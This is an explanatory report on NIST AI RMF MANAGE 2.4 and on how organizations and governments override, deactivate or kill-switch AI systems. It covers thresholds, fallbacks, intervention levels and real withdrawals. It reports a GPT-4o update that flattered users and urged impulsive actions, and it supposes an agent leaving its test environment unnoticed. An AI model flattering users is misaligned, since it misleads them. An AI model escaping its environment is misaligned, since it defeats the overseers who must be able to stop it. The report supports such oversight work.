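# Override and deactivation of AI systems under NIST AI RMF MANAGE 2.4

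## What MANAGE 2.4 asks for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on January 26, 2023. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had directed NIST to produce a resource for managing AI risks. More than 240 organizations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework is for organizations of any size in any sector. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This definition covers credit-scoring models as well as chatbots.

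NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and culture that the other three rely on. In Map, an organization records what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and monitoring. In Manage, the organization puts resources into the risks it has found and responds to them. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks these functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory briefly describes an outcome that an organization should be able to show. MANAGE 2.4 is one of 13 subcategories under Manage, and it covers overriding or deactivating an AI system.

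### The wording

MANAGE 2.4 is a single sentence. It calls for mechanisms that are "in place and applied", and responsibilities that are "assigned and understood", to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes prove "inconsistent with intended use".

A mechanism is in place if it exists before anyone needs it. It might be a setting that routes cases around the model, a credential that an operator can revoke, or a previous version ready to load. It is applied if people use it when the need arises. A mechanism can be in place but not applied, for instance when an organization builds a shutdown command but lets a faulty system run for weeks because nobody wants to lose the revenue. Similarly, a responsibility can be assigned but not understood, as when a policy makes an officer responsible for stopping a system but the officer has never read the policy.

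MANAGE 2.4 does not define "supersede," "disengage," or "deactivate." The Playbook, NIST's companion collection of suggested actions, only equates superseding with bypassing and lists deactivating alongside decommissioning. To see how the three differ, suppose a bank uses a model to detect and block fraudulent card payments.

- To supersede the model is to bypass it or its output by letting a person, another system or an earlier version take over. Analysts might decide the suspicious cases themselves, or last year's model might go back into service.
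- To disengage it is to withdraw it from a task, setting or permission while the rest of it may keep running. The bank could take away its power to block cards and still let it score payments.
- To deactivate it is to stop a model, a component or the whole system from operating, for a time or for good.
- To decommission it is to retire the system permanently and deal with its records and with whatever depends on it, such as a monthly report that draws on the model's scores.

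A bank that has built only a way to shut its AI system down completely can deactivate the system but can't supersede or disengage it, the other two actions MANAGE 2.4 names. Its staff may well delay a shutdown, since each one cuts off the service for all customers.

Either performance or outcomes can meet the condition at the end of the sentence. Performance is how the system works, such as the share of fraudulent payments it catches. Outcomes are the effects on people and organizations. If the bank's branch staff start using the fraud score to decide who may open an account, the outcomes are no longer consistent with the intended use, even though the model works exactly as before. The condition does not mention harm or risk. Performance and outcomes are judged against the purpose, users and setting for which the organization documented and approved the system, so vague documentation makes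 the standard vague.

### The Playbook entry

NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook page that covers MANAGE 2.4, treats the subject more narrowly in some ways and more broadly in others than the text of the subcategory does.

It is narrower because NIST begins with a concession: performance that departs from intended use "does not always increase risk or lead to negative impacts". A translation tool that employees mostly use to polish their emails has wandered from its purpose and may do no damage at all. NIST therefore ties removal to cases where negative impacts do arise, and even there writes only that removal "may be necessary". It gives five such circumstances:

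- The system reaches the end of its lifetime.
- Risks that the organization has detected or identified exceed its tolerance thresholds.
- Adequate mitigation is beyond the organization's capacity.
- The mitigation that is feasible would still fall short of regulations, laws, norms or standards.
- Monitoring reveals an impending risk, and the organization cannot find or carry out a feasible mitigation in time.

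This list broadens the entry. The first item covers systems at the end of their life, which may be doing exactly what their owners intended, so it has nothing to do with departures from intended use. It also fits poorly with NIST's own lead-in about negative impacts. The last item allows an organization to act on a harm that has not yet happened, whereas the subcategory's wording requires a system to "demonstrate" the problem first.

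The last three items also share the assumption that the organization looks for a fix first and removes the system if no adequate fix is available. That order suits a model whose accuracy declines slightly each month, but it is less suited to a fault that spreads in minutes, when an operator would sensibly stop the system before looking for a fix. The fifth item comes closest to covering that case.

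NIST then suggests eight actions, three of which take place before any intervention. The organization regularly reviews its procedures for bypassing the system, including plans for backup systems that keep the business running. It also identifies and regularly reviews the incident thresholds that will trigger a bypass or deactivation. Finally, it uses change management, the practice of tracing what a modification will affect, to learn the upstream and downstream consequences of switching off all or part of the system. In the bank's case, that would mean finding out which other programs read the fraud score before turning it off.

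During the intervention, the organization applies its protocols, resources and metrics to the decision to supersede, bypass or deactivate the system, and it preserves materials for forensic, regulatory and legal review. Preservation is easy to neglect in a hurry. An engineer who restores service by overwriting the faulty model with an older one may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

The other three come afterwards. The organization analyzes the root cause and reviews how its process performed. It sets criteria for redeploying updated components. It decommissions the components that it cannot update to meet those criteria, but keeps them.

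None of the eight suggestions is to try out the mechanism. An organization can review a procedure on paper without ever carrying it out. The entry also lists five questions for organizations to document, on matters such as roles, testing of the AI system and procedures for retiring it, but none concerns how long a stop takes or whether staff have practiced one. The closest suggestion is in the entry for MANAGE 2.3, where NIST suggests that organizations verify their contingency processes, including those for deactivating systems.

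### What it depends on elsewhere in the framework

Most of what an organization needs to carry out MANAGE 2.4 is in seven other subcategories.

- MAP 1.1 is where the organization documents the system's intended purposes, users and settings, without which there is nothing for performance to be inconsistent with.
- MAP 1.5 has the organization determine and document its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it has decided in advance to accept.
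- MEASURE 2.4, which shares a number with MANAGE 2.4 and is easy to confuse with it, is about monitoring the system and its components in production, and so provides the evidence for a decision to intervene.
- MEASURE 2.6 covers regular safety evaluation, including a demonstration that the system can fail safely when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge, and metrics for response times when it fails.
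- GOVERN 1.7 concerns processes for decommissioning and phasing out systems without increasing risk or making the organization less trustworthy.
- MANAGE 2.3 deals with responding to and recovering from risks that nobody knew about beforehand, for which no threshold can exist.
- MANAGE 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan after deployment that includes "appeal and override", along with decommissioning, incident response and recovery.

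The word "override" appears in MANAGE 4.1 but not in MANAGE 2.4, although people often use it for both. A bank employee who unblocks a customer's card after a complaint overrides one decision, and the model keeps running on other payments. If the bank is unblocking hundreds of cards a day, the overrides are a sign that the system's performance no longer fits its intended use, and MANAGE 2.4 applies.

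### Additions for generative AI

On July 26, 2024, NIST published the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a supplement for systems that produce text, images and other content. It repeats the wording of MANAGE 2.4 and lists four suggested actions under it.

The first, MG-2.4-001, is a plan for telling stakeholders that the organization is deactivating or disengaging a system. NIST says the plan should include the reasons, workarounds, the removal of user access, alternative processes and a contact. The action explicitly extends to open-source models, which are a hard case because a developer can stop its own copy of a model but not the copies other people have downloaded. Giving notice may be all it can do about those copies.

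Under MG-2.4-002, the organization has a procedure for escalating incidents to its risk management authority once specific criteria for deactivation or disengagement are met. The criteria may apply to the whole system or to one context of use. A company could therefore stop a chatbot from answering medical questions but let it keep answering questions about parking. Under MG-2.4-003, the organization maintains procedures for fixing the issues that trigger its incident response and gives stakeholders a timeline for the repair. Under MG-2.4-004, which logically precedes the others, the organization sets the criteria that warrant deactivation, in line with its risk tolerance, and reviews them regularly.

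The Profile covers informing people at much greater length than the Playbook does, and it makes escalation a separate step. Neither document sets numeric limits, such as an error rate, a number of incidents or a maximum time to shutdown. NIST leaves each organization to set its own thresholds and decide who may order a stop.

NIST tags each action with the generative AI risks it addresses, and three of the four MANAGE 2.4 actions carry only "Information Security". The communication plan carries "Human-AI Configuration", the label for risks in how people and AI systems work together. None of the four is tagged with confabulation, NIST's term for confidently stated false output, although it is an obvious reason to withdraw a chatbot. Confabulation does appear under MANAGE 3.2, in an action about retraining or decommissioning pre-trained models that perform outside defined limits. A reader who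 searches the Profile by risk could therefore miss the deactivation actions.

### Status and revision

The framework and its companion materials are voluntary. NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps," and organizations may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. NIST does not certify organizations or products against the framework, so a company that advertises conformity with MANAGE 2.4 is relying on its own assessment or a private assessor's.

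NIST also offered no evidence at the launch that the framework works. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), it listed evaluations of effectiveness among its future activities and encouraged users to check periodically whether their own risk management had improved. MANAGE 2.4 is best read as a considered view of what an organization should have, unsupported by any measured effect.

NIST is now revising version 1.0 of the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. MANAGE 2.4 mentions none of these, so a revision confined to that instruction would not change its wording. NIST will update the Playbook after it finishes revising the framework.

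NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists no draft of "AI RMF 2.0", although some vendors have announced one. The page describes version 1.0 as under revision, and its most recent item is a concept note of April 7, 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure. Under the numbering rule in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the first digit changes only with a major revision, and a minor revision would produce version 1.1.

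On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", as far as the law permits. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the operative sentence. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and exempts old rules, contracts and grants, as *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. NIST's renamed topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. Newer guidance uses the new term throughout, including *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An "SI agent" in that document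 is what most people call an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, through software tools, to pursue a goal it has been given.

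## Deciding when to intervene and who decides

NIST leaves thresholds and decision-makers to each organization, so an organization that adopts MANAGE 2.4 has to write its own rule for intervening. The rule needs a monitored measure, such as the AI system's error rate, and a threshold at which a planned intervention begins. The threshold should reflect the organization's risk tolerance. The rule also needs to name a person with the authority to order the intervention, name a deputy for when that person is unavailable, and set a time limit for the decision.

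The time limit is easy to leave out. If there isn't one, a manager can keep asking for another day of data without breaking any rule. One option is to have the operator on duty stop the system by default if neither the manager nor the deputy has decided within two hours.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses an AI system to handle 2,000 claims a day. Normally 0.5% of them go wrong, at an average cost of $400 each. If the insurer stops the system, employees process the claims by hand, with the same error rate but at an extra cost of $6 per claim.

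Let p be the system's current error rate. Switching to employees saves (p − 0.005) × 400 dollars per claim in errors and costs $6 per claim in labor, so stopping pays when

(p − 0.005) × 400 > 6

which means when p is above 0.02, or 2%. That is four times the normal rate. If the insurer stopped the system when errors merely doubled to 1%, it would save $2 per claim and spend $6.

The insurer can't observe p directly and has to estimate it from a sample. Suppose auditors recheck 300 randomly chosen claims each day. A healthy system will average 1.5 errors per sample, but some samples will contain more by chance. The Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events, gives the probability that a day's audit triggers a stop:

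| Errors that trigger a stop | Healthy system (0.5%) | System at 2% | System at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.6% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 71% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 55% | 99.7% |

With a trigger of five errors, the insurer stops a healthy system on about 2% of days, or seven days a year. Each needless day of manual work costs $12,000. A trigger of four would raise needless stops to about 24 a year.

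The audit catches a 2% error rate only 71% of the time, but a missed day costs nothing because stopping and continuing cost the same at that rate. Misses are expensive at higher error rates, but they are also rare. At 5%, each day of delay costs a net 2,000 × (0.045 × 400 − 6) = $24,000, and the audit misses the problem on fewer than one day in a thousand. Any long delay would come from the people involved. If the only manager who can order a stop is away for a three-day weekend, the insurer loses $72,000 at that error rate, far more than it costs to appoint a deputy.

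The calculation leaves out rare, severe harms. Suppose the system wrongly refuses to pay for urgent surgery in one claim out of 10,000. At 2,000 claims a day, this happens about every five days, but a daily sample of 300 would include such a case only about once a month. Auditors would then count it the same as any other error. For harms of this kind, a single confirmed case is a better trigger for intervention than an error rate.

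Audits miss other harms. A customer who gives up on a confusing form files no claim for auditors to recheck. Auditors who consult the same faulty policy database as the system will approve its mistakes.

Profit also creates pressure to keep a system running. The claims department saves $12,000 a day on labor, while customers may bear much of the cost of the system's errors. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, who thinks companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even when one is trivial to build, because a shutdown harms their competitive position and operations. Setting the threshold before any money is at stake helps reduce this pressure, as does giving the authority to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the system.

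### Putting the rule into a form others can check

The Secure Controls Framework, a free catalog of 1,534 controls, addresses MANAGE 2.4 in control AAT-15.2, *Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies* (2026). Under this control, an organization must have a way to set criteria for when to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system and to name who is responsible for doing it. The condition is the same as in MANAGE 2.4. An auditor can therefore check MANAGE 2.4 by asking to see written criteria and the name of the responsible party.

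The control improves on MANAGE 2.4 by adding a requirement for criteria. But it omits NIST's words "applied" and "understood", so a company could pass on paperwork alone. To learn more, an auditor would have to ask for the record of a real stop or a drill and interview the manager.

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) converts the whole AI RMF into a maturity model, which grades how developed an organization's practices are. Two of the 60 statements in its questionnaire cover MANAGE 2.4. In statement 7(k), the organization affirms that it maintains "end-of-life mechanisms" to supersede, disengage or deactivate the system. In 9(i), it affirms that it monitors for issues that would trigger those mechanisms and takes the system offline if they arise. Statement 9(i) thus covers applying the mechanisms, which 7(k) leaves out, although "end-of-life" is an odd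 term for a suspension that may last only a few hours.

Evaluators score each statement from 1 to 5 and give their evidence. The score depends on how fully the organization covers the relevant subcategories, how robust its practice is (for example, whether it is regular, resourced and carried out by trained staff) and how diverse its contributors are. Each criterion is rated low, medium or high, for one, two or three points. Suppose the hypothetical insurer has a complete written procedure for stopping its claims system, but its staff have no training in it and only engineers helped to write it. The insurer gets 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points, which converts to a score of 2.

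The scoring does not measure how quickly a system can be stopped or whether the stop works. The insurer could raise its score by consulting more widely, even if a stop still took three days. Dotan and colleagues acknowledge that an organization can look mature on their model and still perform poorly. They suggest that high scores for Govern with low scores elsewhere may indicate policies that nobody carries out.

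Research into what large companies reported about themselves in 2022 found that 76% reported ethics commitments, specialist staff or public advocacy on AI ethics, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models and 2% reported keeping an incident log. The figures are old, and companies may do more than they disclose. They are also only indirect evidence about MANAGE 2.4, because they don't cover the ability to stop a system. Still, a company with no incident log has little on which to base a threshold for intervening.

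The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* is a public model for assigning authority, written as a template that other government agencies can fill in with their own job titles. An agency sets up its response team before any incident and authorizes it to take the steps it considers necessary to contain one. Staff must report certain events to the team's lead, including declining accuracy, suspected bias and a failure of human oversight. The lead decides whether a report is serious enough to declare an incident, and assembles the team if it is. Managers are responsible for having a backup system. The team talks through a simulated incident in a tabletop exercise at least once a year.

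San José's template sorts incidents into three levels of risk, and the group managing the response grows with the level. At the highest level, it includes executives, public relations staff and elected officials. This makes sense for handling the consequences, but it could delay stopping the system if the team feels it should wait for everyone to join the call. The template has no deputy for the team lead, no numeric thresholds and no deadline for a stop, so an agency that adopts it should add all three.

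### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute software failure. The software was an order router with no AI in it, but the failure is unusually well documented. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

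The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which no longer had a stop condition. The router generated millions of orders from 212 customer orders, resulting in over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

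Before the market opened, starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight also had a threshold, a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, and senior staff noticed the growing position at the opening. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders, and its monitoring screen did not display account limits. Elsewhere in the firm, some trading strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded their limits, so Knight had the means to build such a control.

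Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved and none for incident response. It relied mainly on its technologists, who looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

Reverting to an earlier version can supersede a faulty system, but in Knight's case the fault was in the earlier version. Disconnecting the router would have worked even without a diagnosis. The SEC concluded that Knight's technologists had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

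The loss averaged more than $10 million a minute during the failure. At that rate, a rule to disconnect first and diagnose later could have caused many needless halts and still saved money.

### Stopping more than necessary

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns about the drawbacks of halting a system needlessly. Its argument is based on two properties of a system, observability (how well staff can see what the system is doing and why) and controllability (how precisely they can intervene). Staff who can stop a system but can't see which part is at fault tend to stop all of it.

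The Japan AI Safety Institute advises organizations to contain the smallest possible part of an AI system, for instance by cutting off one data source or switching to another model. If a chatbot looks up answers in a company's files and one file contains personal information by mistake, staff can keep the chatbot running by blocking that file. They may have to shut the chatbot down if they can't find and block the file. The institute illustrates the benefits with hypothetical scenarios rather than measured results, so it remains unclear how often organizations shut down more than they need to.

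A narrow stop requires a diagnosis, which takes time and can be wrong. Knight's staff spent 45 minutes looking for the faulty part and made things worse in the process. The invented insurer loses only $1,000 an hour at a 5% error rate, so it can reasonably spend an hour finding out whether the errors all come from one type of claim. An organization's rule can require stopping everything at once above a certain rate of loss and allow a fixed time to look for a narrower option below it.

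### Who outside the organization can require a stop

Under the amended text of the European Union's AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output. Those people must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Halting safely matters for machinery, where cutting the power mid-movement can be dangerous. Article 14 does not set a threshold at which anyone must stop the system.

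These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

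Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can already request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* interprets this "request" as a power to require action. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules against providers of the most advanced models, with fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission's AI Office will first try technical discussions with the provider, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

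In the United States, the rules for federal agencies come closest to making MANAGE 2.4 mandatory. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, directs agencies to have a plan for suspending any high-impact AI that performs below an appropriate level until they fix it. If they cannot properly mitigate the risk, they must stop using the system. High-impact AI means systems whose outputs materially affect rights, services, safety or sensitive federal resources, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance.

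The memorandum also directs agencies to offer timely human review and appeals to people harmed by a high-impact decision, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Appeals can reveal errors that an agency's own audits miss. These requirements do not bind private companies in their own use of AI.

Several proposals from 2026 would apply to private developers. The best known is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. It would also allow the Secretary of Homeland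 Security to order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million worth of computing. An order could follow either a loss of control or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

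Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) lists penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the capability and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The larger penalty is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered. However, a company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more than $20 million a day, so it could pay the fine out of revenue and keep running. Hall reported that the bill was still in committee in mid-September.

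*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) also cites a Senate bill, a second House bill and an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on September 18, 2026, to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of a kill switch.

### Whether officials should be able to order a shutdown

The main argument for giving officials the power to intervene is that a company weighs its own losses, while much of the harm from a dangerous system would fall on other people. Vermeer's point about incentives applies most to the largest developers, which would lose the most by stopping. Lieu says the federal government needs "clear authority and process", Roll Call reports. Officials may act without a dedicated law, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A statute would at least set the triggers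 in advance and name the official responsible.

Opponents can reply that officials would know less than the operator. Feldgoise and colleagues list what has to be settled before an intervention is ordered: where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how anyone will verify that it worked. Interventions range from disconnecting one chip to cutting power to a data center, and a broad stop may also affect customers who have nothing to do with the incident. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a center for AI safety research at Berkeley, told Hall that people might have to decide before they have all the information. If officials wait until they can count 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, much of the harm will already have happened.

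The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. According to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026), the reason was that superintelligent systems created in the US would overwhelm the country anyway. This is an argument against relying on a national switch, because a British order could not stop a model running on American servers. The argument is weaker in the United States, which has jurisdiction over the developers of such systems, and it doesn't apply to an organization that wants to be able to stop its own systems.

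These objections apply mostly to the power to issue orders. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability leaves the decision with the company, which knows its system best, and it would be useful even if no official ever gave an order. The case for the ordering power is less certain because it depends on whether the Department of Homeland Security could, within hours during an incident, answer the questions Feldgoise and colleagues raise about a system it does not run.

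## Taking a system out of service and bringing it back

Anyone who decides to intervene has to choose how much to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues sort the options into intervention levels, which range from the software an AI system uses to the chips and buildings it runs on. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with the technical control to carry out a stop there. That party may be someone other than the AI system's developer or owner.

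### Levels of intervention

Suppose a retailer has an AI agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds. The retailer rents the model from a supplier and runs the rest of the agent on a cloud company's machines. It could stop the agent at any of these levels:

| Level | What stops | What keeps running | What else is disrupted | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | One refund | All other refunds and replies | One customer waits for an employee | Any trained employee |
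| Tool or credential | All refunds by the agent | Answers to questions | Other programs that share the credential | The retailer's IT staff |
| Component | The agent's search of order records | General answers | More customers phone, because the answers are vaguer | The retailer's IT staff |
| Model version | The current version | The agent, on an earlier version | Instructions written for the current version may work badly | The retailer, if the supplier still offers the earlier version |
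| Whole service | The agent | The website and phone lines | Employees take over every conversation | The retailer |
| Network | The agent's contact with other systems | Its software, now cut off | Other programs that use the same connection | The retailer's network staff or the cloud company |
| Hardware | Everything on the affected machines | Any copies elsewhere | The cloud company's other customers | The cloud company |

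The options in the lower rows are usually more disruptive, but Feldgoise and colleagues point out that each level has both narrow and broad options. For example, a network owner can block one address or cut the connections between many addresses. Blocking one address may therefore be less disruptive than shutting down the retailer's agent.

The right level also depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company running it can block the criminal's network address or restrict access to the model. If an agent has left its test environment unnoticed, the response may require several broader stops at once, and the owners of those stops would have to coordinate.

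Staff should then check that the stop worked. Some services keep accepting a login token until it expires, even after an administrator has revoked the credential behind it. The retailer's staff should try to issue a test refund with the old token and confirm that it fails.

### Three real withdrawals

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users complained, and on April 28 OpenAI began to supersede the updated model with an earlier version. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that all free users had the earlier version and that he hoped paid users would have it later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

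OpenAI could fall back on the earlier version, which let it keep ChatGPT in service for its 500 million users. It had weighted users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings too heavily in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Before releasing future updates, OpenAI planned to change its training methods, add guardrails and let more users test features.

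On November 11, 2026, California barred the driverless taxis of Waymo, an Alphabet company, from its freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. On November 18 its cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Trips that would have used freeways could still be made on city streets, but more slowly. Waymo cannot return to California's freeways until the state lifts its ban.

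This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. Before the first, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, in one event on April 11 and five on April 19. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing these events on April 20, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo confirmed a freeway pause in May, more than two weeks later, and kept its cars on surface streets while it updated their software. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports a total of 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area and a recall of 4,000 vehicles.

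Anthropic deactivated its two most advanced models on June 12, 2026, because the US Commerce Department forced it to through export controls. It restored them 19 days later, on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The deactivation resulted from a government order rather than a finding under MANAGE 2.4, but Anthropic's customers needed another model in the meantime, as they would have after such a finding. Any customer that used one of the two models as the backup for the other lost both at once.

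### A fallback that can carry the load

The earlier example assumed that the insurer still had enough employees to take over 2,000 claims a day from its AI system. If one person can process 40 claims a day, the insurer needs 50 people. Suppose it has kept only 20 since it introduced the system. They process 800 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 1,200 a day and reaches 6,000 after five days. If the restored system can handle 2,600 claims a day, the insurer needs another 10 days to clear the backlog. During the stop, employees should take urgent claims first, such as those for surgery.

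The insurer can avoid some of this by keeping more trained staff, which costs money every day, or by keeping an older model ready. The older model needs regular tests because a change to the claims form could leave it unable to read new claims.

### Dependencies and half-finished actions

Stopping a system also affects the programs connected to it. Upstream programs may keep sending it data until a queue fills up, and downstream programs may mishandle the missing output. If the bank in the earlier example turns off its fraud model, the payment program will stop receiving scores. It might then approve or block every payment, depending on how its programmers handled missing scores. The bank should find out which before it needs to turn the model off.

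Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, gives a method for finding such connections before an incident. An organization lists the accounts, keys and tokens that its programs use to log in to one another, maps how data flows through the AI system, and documents how the system fails. It then draws up a decision tree showing what it can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

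Agents can also leave actions half finished. Suppose the retailer's agent handles a refund in three steps: it approves the refund, pays the customer and closes the case. If staff stop it just after the payment, the case stays open and an employee may pay the customer again. The retailer could let the agent finish its current refund but start no new ones. It could also give every refund a unique number so that the payment system rejects duplicates, which works even if the agent stops abruptly. Staff should also cancel anything the agent has scheduled, such as a payment due the next morning.

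A driverless car that stops in a freeway lane could cause a crash, so the safe end state may be parked off the next exit.

Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reliably undone. An organization can require a person to approve these actions, but this slows the agent down. In guidance published on May 1, 2026, and quoted by TinyFish, US cybersecurity agencies and their counterparts in four other countries told organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" when they deploy agents.

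### Practicing the stop

The October 2026 key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA recommend the drills that the Playbook's entry for MANAGE 2.4 leaves out. The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they note that the practices may also suit those who deploy them. Before an incident, an organization should:

- write a policy that sets out its response to defined scenarios, and build infrastructure to enforce the policy automatically;
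- build mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, after a near-miss as well as after an incident;
- run drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting.

Automatic enforcement would have helped Knight Capital, whose staff didn't read the 97 warning emails. But it can also stop a healthy system by mistake, so it works best where the stop is narrow and easy to reverse. It suits revoking the retail agent's refund credential but is a poor fit for shutting down a hospital's scheduling system.

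A useful drill is to turn the system off for an hour on a quiet day and time each step. The insurer would learn how long its staff take to find the right command and how many claims they can process by hand.

### Keeping the evidence

To find out what went wrong, investigators need to know the model's version and settings, the instructions and inputs it received, its outputs, and the tools it used. If it looked up documents, they also need those documents as they stood at the time. On the retailer's cloud machines, a sensible order is to cut the network connection, copy the memory and disk, store the copies where the agent's credentials don't work, and then switch the machines off, since switching them off erases the memory.

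This takes time that a fast-moving fault may not allow. Organizations can continuously send logs to separate storage, so that most of the evidence is already safe when someone orders a stop. Separate logs matter even more for organizations that follow another of the key practices and use single-use infrastructure for their agents, because deleting a machine after one task also deletes any evidence they haven't copied elsewhere.

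Detailed guidance on evidence is still to come. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's bulletin about the report from its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, includes evidence collection among the areas for further work.

### Deciding that a system can return

Root-cause analysis should produce an explanation that staff can test. If the insurer thinks an outdated policy database caused the system's errors, it should be able to reproduce them with the old database and eliminate them with the updated one. If it can't, it may have fixed the wrong problem.

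Passing that test shows that the repair works on known cases, but the insurer also needs evidence about the overall error rate. It can run the repaired system alongside its employees and compare the results without acting on the system's decisions. In the earlier example, a healthy system gets 0.5% of claims wrong, and stopping the system is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds 2%. Suppose the insurer checks 530 randomly chosen claims and returns the system to service if it finds no more than five errors. Under the Poisson approximation used earlier, a healthy system has about a 95% chance of passing, while a system with a 2% error rate has about a 5% chance.

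A smaller test would be less useful. If the insurer required no errors in 150 claims, a system with a 2% error rate would also pass only about 5% of the time, but a healthy system would fail more often than not. The insurer would then keep paying for manual work it didn't need.

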